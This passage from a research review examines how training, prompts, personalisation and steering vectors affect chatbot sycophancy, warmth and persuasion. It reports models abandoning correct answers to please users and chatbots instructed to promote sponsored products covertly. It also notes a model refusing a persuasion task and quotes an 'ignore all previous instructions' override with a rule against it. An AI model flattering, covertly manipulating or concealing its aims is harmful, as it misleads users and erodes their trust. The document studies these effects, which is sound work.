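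For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), made this comparison for two models. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, probably caused the loss of accuracy.

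But a cold arm is not a neutral one. Let *g* be the change in errors from any fine-tuning on these conversations, *w* the further change from the warm style and *c* the further change from the cold style. Then

warm − original = *g* + *w*

cold − original = *g* + *c*

warm − cold = *w* − *c*.

If the cold model makes as many errors as the original, *g* + *c* is zero. That could mean fine-tuning did no damage, or that it did some and the direct, concise cold style offset it. A version trained on the unaltered replies would give *g* alone, and subtracting its errors from the warm model's would give *w*.

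Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this neutral arm in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, with either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table averages their results over the three models for the three question sets scored as simple accuracy in both studies.

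| Questions | Original model | Trained on unaltered replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 56.3% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% |

Training on the unaltered replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones. In these models *g* is about 6 points and *w* is about zero, so anyone who only compared the models before and after warmth training would have wrongly attributed the loss to warmth.

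This doesn't settle what happened in the larger models. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and tested only small models, which may be easier to damage. In the earlier study, only the smallest model lost general knowledge. The cold arm covered models with at least 32 billion parameters, and *g* could be close to zero for them. One of its three comparisons is weaker than the others because the researchers had to train the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one.

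Shi and colleagues also did not test agreement with false beliefs. Their sycophancy test uses questions about opinions, and the original models went against the user in only about 4% to 6% of cases, so that rate had little room to fall.

Prompting also avoids the problem, because it involves no training and *g* is zero by design. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm also reduced accuracy, though less consistently than fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues gave the same kind of instruction to GPT-4o-mini, and its score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. A small Llama model got worse at medical reasoning but much better at arithmetic, possibly because the longer prompt helped it to reason. Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy by itself, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the task. A steering vector for relationship-seeking would also change the trait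 without further training.

Even a well-matched neutral control can change a model unexpectedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies fine-tuning data that makes models misbehave well beyond the subject of the training. Nearly every harmful dataset has a control with the same prompts and format but harmless replies. Most controls barely changed the models, but training on secure code shifted one model by 0.275 on the study's scale, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Without that control, the researchers would have attributed all of the change seen after training on insecure code to the insecure code itself.

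People confirmed that the warm models sounded warmer, but none of the warmth studies measured whether people were more likely to believe a warm model's false answers.

### Which stage introduces flattery

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer replies that agree with them, and training on those preferences teaches models to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three open models whose developers had released a checkpoint from every stage of training. The table shows scores averaged over the three models.

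| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters or validates the user when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training changed little. Validation in advice rose by 31 points during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed level. One of the largest later increases came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a stage unrelated to approval. It raised the rate at which one model, OLMo 3, sided with the user from 82% to 94%.

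These results cover three training recipes, and a company that trains on its own users' ratings may get different results. Supervised fine-tuning could also pass on the effects of preferences indirectly if the example replies came from a model that had already learned to please people.

People favor validating replies less consistently than the common explanation implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human choices, including Chatbot Arena, the source of Wen and colleagues' general reward model. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

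Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy start at different stages. They gave 13 checkpoints multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Instead of only counting changed answers, they measured how far the model's preferred answer was ahead of the suggested one:

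push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it.

If a user's claim shifts a model's preference by 2 toward another answer, the model changes its answer if the original answer led by 1, but not if it led by 3. A model can therefore change its answers less often after training just because it has become more confident, even though the user's claim still shifts its preference as much as before.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable speaker. The second kind of sycophancy was dropping an answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained checkpoint dropped them more often than its base model.

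This seems to contradict the first row of the table, where base models gave in the most, but the tests differed. Yang and colleagues included reasons and citations in their objections and had another model judge free-form answers, which base models write poorly. Yao and colleagues read the answer directly from the model's probabilities. They also sent a neutral follow-up that only asked for the final answer, to distinguish giving in from inconsistency. Yao and colleagues' results are better evidence on bare objections, but they don't show how base models respond to a user who argues.

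### Whether flattery changes what people believe

Experiments show that flattering replies can affect people's judgement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people read about a conflict with another person and then read a randomly assigned AI reply that either affirmed what they had done or took the view that most people would take. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. The sycophantic versions left people less willing to repair the relationship. However, the researchers assigned people to different styles of reply rather than to models from different stages of training.

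Flattery can also strengthen a belief without any false statement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyzes what happens when an AI picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis. Suppose a hidden rule allows any whole number from 1 to 100, but the user suspects that it allows only even ones, and the AI offers five even numbers as examples. All five fit the true rule, but each is twice as likely under the user's rule, so a perfectly rational user should multiply the odds on the wrong rule by 2⁵, or 32. Five random examples would probably include an odd number, which would refute the user's rule.

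In the accompanying experiment, people tried to discover a rule about numbers. One group of 105 people used GPT with its default behaviour, while another saw random examples of the true rule, which often went against what they expected. In the GPT group, confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first and third rounds, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10. The experiment measures belief and tests a model that nobody had altered to flatter. But it used only one version of GPT, so it can't show which part of GPT's training was responsible.

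Some studies show that training changes how much a model flatters, and others show that flattery affects people. Nobody has yet tested both links in one experiment by randomly assigning people to use versions of a model from before and after the same training stage, then measuring their beliefs.

Such an experiment would have to measure how far people move in the direction of their initial view, instead of using the outcome measure from the *Science* study. A flattering model pushes people further towards the view they already hold. If half of them move from 30 to 25 and the other half from 70 to 75, the average stays at 50 and the measured persuasive effect is zero, although everyone has become more extreme. Researchers would need about 2,800 people to detect a 2-point difference between any two of three versions of the model (original, neutrally trained and warm), assuming no more noise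 than in the *Science* study.

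## Changing the instructions and the information a model has about its user

Instructions are the easiest factor to test separately. Researchers write several system prompts, assign one at random to each conversation, and leave the model's weights unchanged, so differences in size or training can't explain a gap between the groups. In the earlier notation, they measure *E*(*s*, *t*, *p′*) − *E*(*s*, *t*, *p*). A model can only respond to a prompt using what it learned in training, so the same instruction may make one model more persuasive and another less so.

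### Eight strategies compared

Hackenburg and colleagues used the same eight prompts in all three of their studies. One simply asked the model to be persuasive, and the other seven each described a strategy. The information prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, worked best. It moved opinion 2.29 points further than the plain prompt (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75), while the next-best prompt moved it 1.37 points further (0.92 to 1.81). Compared with the control group, the information prompt had an effect of 10.60 points and the plain prompt 8.34, a difference the paper reports as 27%.

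Instructions to use moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of values the listener already holds) or deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views first) each made the models significantly less persuasive than the plain prompt did. Earlier research had found that both strategies can work for human persuaders. Deep canvassing may have done poorly because conversations averaged only seven turns, and a model that spends the first few asking questions has fewer left to make its case. The experiment tested only these instructions on these models, so it does not show that the strategies are weak in general.

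Even within this experiment, the information prompt's advantage depended on the model. It was significantly larger for GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 release of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 release.

### The information prompt does not help every model

Chen and colleagues reused the information prompt and compared it with a plain prompt of their own. The table shows how many percentage points each prompt added to the share of people on the chatbot's side, averaged over the issues of immigration and the minimum wage.

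| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August 2025) | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
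| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

Across all models combined, the information prompt produced no clear gain on this measure. The measure misses some shifts in opinion, such as from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". On the full five-point scale, the information prompt did better on both issues in both experiments, but never by more than 0.06 points.

The evidence is strongest that the information prompt made GPT less persuasive. In November, each model argued for and against both policies, and GPT-5 was less persuasive with the prompt in all four cases on both measures. On the five-point scale, Claude and Grok were more persuasive with it in all four cases, and Gemini's results were mixed. The differences the table shows for these three models in August could be due to chance.

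Differences between developers don't explain the pattern, since the same prompt had worked very well for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The gain of 2.29 points is an average over one set of models, so an untested model may not show the same gain.

### What else a prompt changes

The two prompts that Chen and colleagues compared differ in much more than information. The plain prompt tells the model to reply concisely and doesn't forbid it to reveal its purpose. In a sample conversation in the appendix, the chatbot introduces itself as an AI "designed to discuss and persuade". The information prompt gives the model the role of a canvasser, forbids it to reveal its goal, and tells it to use new facts, analogies and cited studies instead of emotional appeals, with no instruction to be brief. The differences in the table are the combined effect of all these changes. Hackenburg and colleagues generally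 told their models not to reveal the goal, so secrecy is unlikely to explain the differences between their strategies. It also means that "plain" referred to different conditions in the two studies.

An instruction can also change features of the conversation that aren't mentioned in it. The table shows some of a language model's average ratings of the November conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5.

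| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4.5, plain | Claude Sonnet 4.5, information | GPT-5, plain | GPT-5, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named sources and numbers | 2.26 | 4.57 | 1.76 | 4.83 |
| Questions about the user | 3.83 | 3.53 | 4.04 | 2.81 |
| Rapport and affirmation | 3.43 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.69 |
| Appeals to morals and values | 3.38 | 2.59 | 3.03 | 2.16 |
| Calls to action | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.81 | 1.20 |

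Both models cited far more evidence when asked to, but GPT-5 also asked many fewer questions and showed less warmth, while Claude changed little in either respect. This may be why the prompt made GPT-5 less persuasive, but the researchers can't confirm it because they did not assign these features separately. For the same reason, the success of the information prompt elsewhere does not prove that the facts themselves persuaded people.

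A further weakness is that one paragraph of text has to stand for a whole strategy. Write the effect of a prompt as

effect = *μ* + *u*,

where *μ* is the average effect of all reasonable wordings of the strategy and *u* is the peculiarity of the wording that the researchers happened to choose. With one wording per strategy, *u* can't be separated from *μ*, and recruiting more people doesn't help. Suppose *u* has a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two strategies then carries a wording error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, even in an experiment of unlimited size. The information prompt's lead of 2.29 points would probably survive an error like that, but the next-best prompt's lead of 1.37 might not. Writing five versions of each prompt would cut the error to about 0.6 points.

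The wording of a request can determine whether a model complies. While preparing the disclosure experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 Terra refused in 5 of 10 test runs to argue for a flat tax that would raise taxes for people on lower incomes. When they changed the proposal to say that some of these people might pay more, the model complied in all 10. If one prompt leads to more refusals than another, its lower average effect may be due to those refusals rather than a weaker strategy.

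Users can also try to talk a model out of its instructions, because a system prompt is text at the start of the conversation and a user can write text that contradicts it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* instructed its shopping assistants to refuse any request to "ignore all previous instructions". None of these experiments reports how often people tried this or succeeded. When users succeed, comparing prompts measures the effect of giving the instruction, which is smaller than the effect of the model following it. Users can't talk a model out of a steering vector, because it acts on the model's activations.

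### Three ways of using information about the user

Personalisation changes what the model knows about the listener, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested it in three forms. In Study 1 they added the person's initial opinion and written reasons to the prompt. In Study 2 they fine-tuned models on conversations of which about half came with data about the user. These data covered the opinion and reasons plus nine further items:

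- age, gender and education
- ideology, party and political knowledge
- trust in AI
- confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to the person

The third form, in Studies 2 and 3, gave the same data to the reward model in a random half of the conversations.

Taken together, the three forms added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a fifth of what the information prompt added. No form added more than 1 point in any study, and the richer data had no obvious advantage over the simple prompt. The effect is real, but few experiments could find it, because with the noise of Study 2, detecting 0.43 points with 80% power takes about 19,000 people in each group.

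One likely reason for the small effect is that a model without personal data can still learn about the user during the conversation. It can ask questions, and people reveal a lot when they explain why they disagree. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' experiments had no profile of the user, yet every model scored between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5 for answering the person's own earlier claims, under both prompts. The 0.43 points therefore measure what advance information adds when the model is already adapting to the user. A model that writes a single message cannot ask questions first, so the same information might help it more.

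### Why other experiments found larger effects

Two widely cited papers suggest that personalisation is much more powerful. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to the reader's psychological profile could be more persuasive than unmatched messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts findings like these with large studies in which personalisation added little to a strong generic prompt. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons.

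Dalmiere and colleagues attribute an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion in the GPT-4 debates to personalisation. But *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes the comparison as one between personalised GPT-4 and humans. On that reading, the increase combines the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human with the effect of giving it personal data, and only the second is an effect of personalisation. The gain also looks larger in odds than in the share of people persuaded. If half would otherwise have been persuaded, 81.2% higher odds would raise that share to 64%.

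The measured effect of personalisation can also depend on the study's method. According to Yazan and colleagues, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran three experiments for *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025) in which every chatbot adapted to the political preferences that users had given. A later analysis of the conversations ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. The team then ran a fourth experiment that included a group without personalised replies, and found that personalisation made no significant difference. The randomised comparison is better evidence because it may be easier for a chatbot to personalise its case to someone who is talkative and open to persuasion.

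A study can also choose a comparison message that is worse than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations and included messages personalised for the wrong kind of reader. These did worse than generic messages in both of its studies, whereas correctly personalised messages beat generic ones in only one. Comparing matched with mismatched messages gives

matched − mismatched = (matched − generic) + (generic − mismatched),

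and the second part is damage from a bad fit. A campaign that could send everyone a good generic message would gain only the first part.

The kind of data may matter too. In a paper that Yazan and colleagues discuss, Teeny and Matz argue that matching a message to someone's age or party does nothing if the person doesn't care about those things, and that matching it to personality or moral values should work better. The small effect in the *Science* study doesn't rule out a larger one from psychological profiles, because its data included no personality test. But the data did include people's own reasons for their opinion, which ought to be at least as useful for arguing with them.

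Small samples probably exaggerate some of the published effects. With 200 people per group and as much noise as in Study 2, an estimate must reach about 2.9 points to be significant. If the true effect were 0.43 points, any significant gain would be at least seven times the true effect. There is also little evidence to pool, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found only one study that explicitly implemented personalisation.

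Yazan and colleagues found in an experiment that tailoring explanations to a person can reduce persuasion. They asked 407 people in the UK to judge a risk budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier in a fictional city. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but in half of the conversations it said it would explain them through the person's work, studies or hobbies, and added suitable analogies. The researchers also varied the assistant's warmth, using praise and emojis.

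The neutral, untailored assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone reduced this effect by 7.1 points on a 100-point scale, and warmth alone reduced it by 7.2. Combining them reduced it by 3.6 points, a difference that chance could explain. The versions did not detectably differ in their effect on people's decisions. In each version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget changed their minds.

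The estimated loss from tailoring is imprecise, with an interval from about 0.6 to 13.6 points. Tailored answers were also easier to read and about 21 words longer, and the loss was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for both differences. More importantly, the treatment differed from the one in the *Science* study. The assistant showed that it had information about the user without changing its arguments, while the models in that UK study could use people's opinions and reasons to choose what to argue. Personal data may help a little when a model uses them to choose its arguments, and may reduce persuasion when it only displays them.

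### Hiding the aim or disclosing it

Designers also decide how open a persuasive chatbot is about its purpose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book, most of them with the help of a chatbot running on one of five commercial models. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored. When the chatbot just listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people picked one. When its instructions were to push them, 61.2% did. When its instructions were to push them subtly, so that customers would not notice, the share fell to 40.7%, and people's average score for identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%.

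The ordinary persuasion prompt told the chatbot to push hard but already forbade it to mention sponsorship, so this was not a comparison of open with secret persuasion. Under that prompt, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, compared with 29 more under the subtle prompt, and they linked sponsored books to the customer's tastes much more often. The drop of 20.5 points is therefore mostly due to the chatbots pushing less hard under the subtle prompt.

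The researchers also ran the two versions in separate waves, in January and February 2026, so the groups were not strictly randomised against each other, but a comparison within the February wave supports the result. In another version, the chatbot pushed sponsored books under a visible "Sponsored" label, after a warning that it would promote some products. It succeeded with 55.5% of people, compared with 40.7% for the subtle version. Its success rate was not significantly lower than the January version's 61.2%.

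Disclosure mattered much more in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. All 1,500 participants talked to GPT-5.6 Terra, which used the information prompt to argue for one of 60 policies. The researchers picked these policies because people had been relatively easy to persuade on them in the *Science* study. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the notice on the survey page differed.

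| Notice | Average movement towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label, persuasive aim and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Disclosing the aim and instructions reduced the movement in opinions by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), after adjustment for initial opinions. The label made no meaningful difference, probably because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group, including the one that saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

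These figures are changes from before to after, and the experiment had no group without persuasion, so they are not strictly persuasive effects. The differences between the notices are still sound because the researchers assigned the notices at random. But the full notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order not to reveal its goal, and reading that order may have put people off more than learning the goal itself. This could be one reason the bookshop warning, which mentioned promotion but quoted no secret orders, did so little. Another may be that people expect a shop to promote its products.

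The disclosure result makes GPT's poor results with the information prompt more puzzling. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, that prompt barred the chatbot from revealing its aim, while the plain prompt did not. If people resist a chatbot that admits it wants to persuade them, this secrecy should have given the information prompt an advantage, yet both GPT models did better with the plain prompt.

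## Adjusting a trait inside the model with steering vectors

A steering vector changes the numbers that a model computes while it writes, instead of changing the text it reads, as a system prompt does. Researchers can set the vector's strength to any value, so they can compare a slightly friendlier version of a model with a much friendlier one while keeping the weights and the prompt the same.

### Activations and layers

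A language model turns each token of a conversation into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. These numbers are the model's activations. For each token, a layer combines information from that token and the earlier ones, then adds the result to the token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's list into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers for each token.

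Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, *v*, to the activations at one layer:

*h′* = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is a token's ordinary activations and *λ* is the strength. A positive *λ* pushes the model towards the trait, a negative *λ* pushes it away, and zero changes nothing. Every later layer works from the shifted activations, so adding a vector at one layer can affect the whole reply.

The simplest way to find *v* is to subtract one average activation from another. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 50 moral dilemmas and instructed it to answer either altruistically or selfishly. They recorded the activations for both kinds of answer and subtracted the selfish average from the altruistic one. The subtraction largely cancels out whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as their subject matter. They then added *v* at layer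 20 while the model played simple economic games. When the model had $100 and could share it with another player, it gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3.

### Training a vector for relationship-seeking

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues used a more elaborate method in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary a broad trait that included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, confiding in users and showing an interest in them.

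Three language models wrote thousands of short test conversations, and a fourth graded them so that the researchers could drop the weaker ones. This produced 16,141 training and test examples, each with two possible replies to the same message. One reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. For each pair, define

*g* = log [π(*r*₊ | *A* + *dv*) ÷ π(*r*₊ | *A*)] − log [π(*r*₋ | *A* + *dv*) ÷ π(*r*₋ | *A*)].

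*A* is the activations at the chosen layer, *r*₊ the relationship-seeking reply and *r*₋ the relationship-avoiding one. π is the probability that the remaining layers give to a reply, and *d* is +1 or −1, picked at random. So *g* measures how far the vector raises the probability of the warm reply relative to the cold one. It resembles the quantity *h* in preference optimisation, except that the model's weights stay fixed and training changes only the 8,192 numbers in *v*. The loss is

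*L* = −average of log σ(*d* × *β* × *g*),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* was 0.1. When *d* is +1, the software adds the vector, and the loss falls as the warm reply becomes more likely. When *d* is −1, it subtracts the vector, and the loss falls as the cold reply becomes more likely.

A vector of zeros gives *g* = 0 and a loss of 0.69. If adding a nonzero vector raises *g* to 10, the loss falls to 0.31. A *g* of 10 means that the warm reply has become about 22,000 times as likely relative to the cold one. Because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a change of only about 10% per token produces this difference in a reply of 100 tokens.

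Training in both directions addresses a weakness of simple subtraction, which can increase the trait it is meant to reduce. When Sun and Zhang applied their altruism vector in reverse, the model became slightly more selfish at first, but beyond a strength of −2 it began offering more money in two of the games.

Kirk and colleagues trained 32 vectors at different layers in two sizes of Llama. They looked for a vector that changed the trait strongly with little damage to coherence, and chose one at layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model. Middle layers worked best. Early layers process low-level features of the text, and late layers are close to choosing the next word. Layer 31 was a good place to add a vector, but that doesn't mean the model stores friendliness there.

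The trials used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. For comparison, the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same trait. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a strength of 0.28.

### Checking the treatment before the trial

If a friendlier model is also less coherent or worse at reasoning, people may be reacting to those flaws rather than to its friendliness. The researchers therefore had 297 people rate conversations at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. Ratings of relationship-seeking rose roughly linearly with strength, and coherence ratings showed no significant trend between −1 and +1.

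Human ratings were a useful check because the vector had been chosen using grades from language models. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people of text steered towards different emotions. The correlation between human and automatic ratings of quality averaged 0.78 but ranged from 0.16 to 0.99, so an automatic grader that agrees well with people on average can still agree poorly in a particular case.

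Kirk and colleagues also ran 12 standard benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and safety. At steering strengths between −1 and +1, most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. Performance degraded more at ±1.5, so they kept to the narrower range.

Another check used simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through the conversation, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool. The steered model's trait score moved by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, while the scores of prompted models dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points. This is good evidence that users can't easily override a strong vector by asking. But the test used strengths of ±1.5, and the weaker vectors in the trials may have been easier to override. The unsteered Llama changed its style about as easily as the prompted models, so the main analysis compares positive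 strengths with negative ones and leaves out zero.

The researchers argue that steering also gives finer control than prompting. Each unit of strength raised the steered Llama's trait score by 2.39 points, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4o and 1.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when prompted for matching levels of the trait. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the comparison changes the model as well as the method, and the size of a "unit" of prompting depends on how the researchers worded each level. The steeper slope means that the vector covered a wider range of behaviour between −1 and +1, but more extreme prompts might have covered it too. A clearer advantage is that a researcher can set a vector's strength to 0.3 or 0.35, a difference that would be very hard to put into words.

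*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steering and prompting on the same models. Adding constant vectors at every layer beat prompting on two of three models. A method that calculated a different steering strength for each activation beat prompting on all three.

### What four weeks of conversation changed

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults were to talk to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and were questioned again about a month later. Both trials also randomised the topic (the person's own life or UK policy) and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

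The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking version in the four-week trial with those who had a relationship-avoiding one.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
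| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |

Relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth, as the novelty partly wore off. Attachment grew over the same period. Sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and rose faster with the friendlier ones.

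Many outcomes did not change linearly with steering strength. Engagement and attachment peaked at about +0.5 and were lower at +1. Testing only strengths of 0 and +1 would have missed the peak and could have made friendliness seem less important than it is.

The differences in the table can also hide a curve. Suppose an outcome follows

*f*(*λ*) = *aλ* + *bλ*² + *cλ*³.

The average at the two positive strengths minus the average at the two negative ones is then 1.5*a* + 1.125*c*. The *b* drops out because squaring removes the sign of *λ*. If an outcome is equally high at both extremes and low in the middle, the difference is zero even though strength has a large effect. Something like this happened at the end of the trial, when people could choose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI. Many did so with the moderately friendly version, and many did with the coldest one. The averages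 at positive and negative strengths did not differ significantly, although the curve varied significantly with strength.

The result closest to persuasion concerns the belief that AI is conscious. This belief was 4.93 points higher after four weeks with a relationship-seeking version, but only 0.88 points higher (not significant) after a single session. Kirk and colleagues conclude that changing this belief requires repeated interaction. That is plausible, but the people who had one session answered the question about a month later, so a short-lived effect could have faded. The researchers also did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

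These results show that the vector influenced people's attachment and their beliefs about AI, but not that it made the model better at persuading people on an assigned issue. People can become fond of a chatbot without adopting its views on a topic such as taxation. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) treats relationship-seeking and persuasion as separate capabilities.

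Data from the same trials may answer this question. In the policy conversations, the model argued for a proposal, and people rated their support before and after. In weekly tasks, the model also discussed moral dilemmas or giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The paper doesn't report how the strength of the vector affected people's support for the proposals or the results of the weekly tasks. The team plans to publish its analysis of the moral and charity tasks separately.

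A new persuasion trial at the same five strengths would need about 3,700 people to detect a straight-line rise of 2 points between −1 and +1, assuming as much noise as in Study 2 of the *Science* paper. Testing only the two extremes would require half as many people but couldn't reveal a peak between them.

### Whether the vector changed one trait

Random assignment shows that the vector caused the differences between groups, but the vector may have changed more than friendliness, so friendliness may not be the cause.

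The steering also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range of strengths, but if the score rose fairly evenly, it still differed by about 34 points between their coldest and friendliest versions. People may have felt understood because the AI was warm, because it agreed with them, or both. Fine-tuning a model for warmth also makes these explanations hard to separate.

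The vector also made the AI seem to know people better. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points higher for personalisation, even when the model had no access to earlier conversations. Since the trait includes simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, the rise in belief that AI is conscious could have come from the model's statements about itself rather than from a growing bond.

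Researchers could separate friendliness from agreement by building a second vector for agreement and varying both in a factorial design, so that some people talk to a warm model that readily disagrees. This works only if each vector mostly changes its own trait. Buchan (2026) found in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* that a vector meant to reduce sycophancy did not meet that condition.

In the test, Buchan asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whether it agreed with each side of a question. On some questions it agreed with whatever the user said, accepting both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On established facts it usually agreed only with the correct side. Buchan then steered the model by adding a vector equal to its average activations before disagreement minus those before agreement. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, but agreement with correct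 statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14%. A test with only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model rejected nearly all of them even without steering.

The two kinds of agreement occupied largely separate regions of the model's activations, yet the vector overlapped equally with both. So even when researchers can tell two traits apart inside a model, they can't assume that a vector will change one without the other. Buchan tested only the simple subtraction method, and a trained vector might be more selective.

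### What steering does not do reliably

Relationship-seeking may be unusually well suited to steering. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviours in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and compared them with prompts given to the same model. A language model scored how well the replies displayed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
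|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked well for general dispositions and badly when the model had to draw on particular knowledge. This matters for persuasion because the most effective prompt in the *Science* study was a request for facts and evidence. A vector might make a model more inclined to cite evidence without helping it find evidence that fits the argument, though nobody has tested this.

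Steered replies were also much less relevant to the question, scoring 44 out of 100 compared with about 80 for prompted ones. As the steering strength increased, the target behaviour typically grew stronger and then faded as the text became incoherent. These results probably understate what steering can do. Bas and Novak steered at only one layer and made each vector from about 200 examples, whereas Kirk and colleagues used nearly 16,000. In a separate test, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples still work at higher strengths.

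Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering works on average, but its effect varies from one input to the next and is unreliable for many behaviours. Two people assigned to +0.5 in a trial may therefore see quite different amounts of the trait. The comparison between groups remains valid, but it measures the effect of assigning a strength, and the same strength could produce a different amount of the trait in conversations on another subject.

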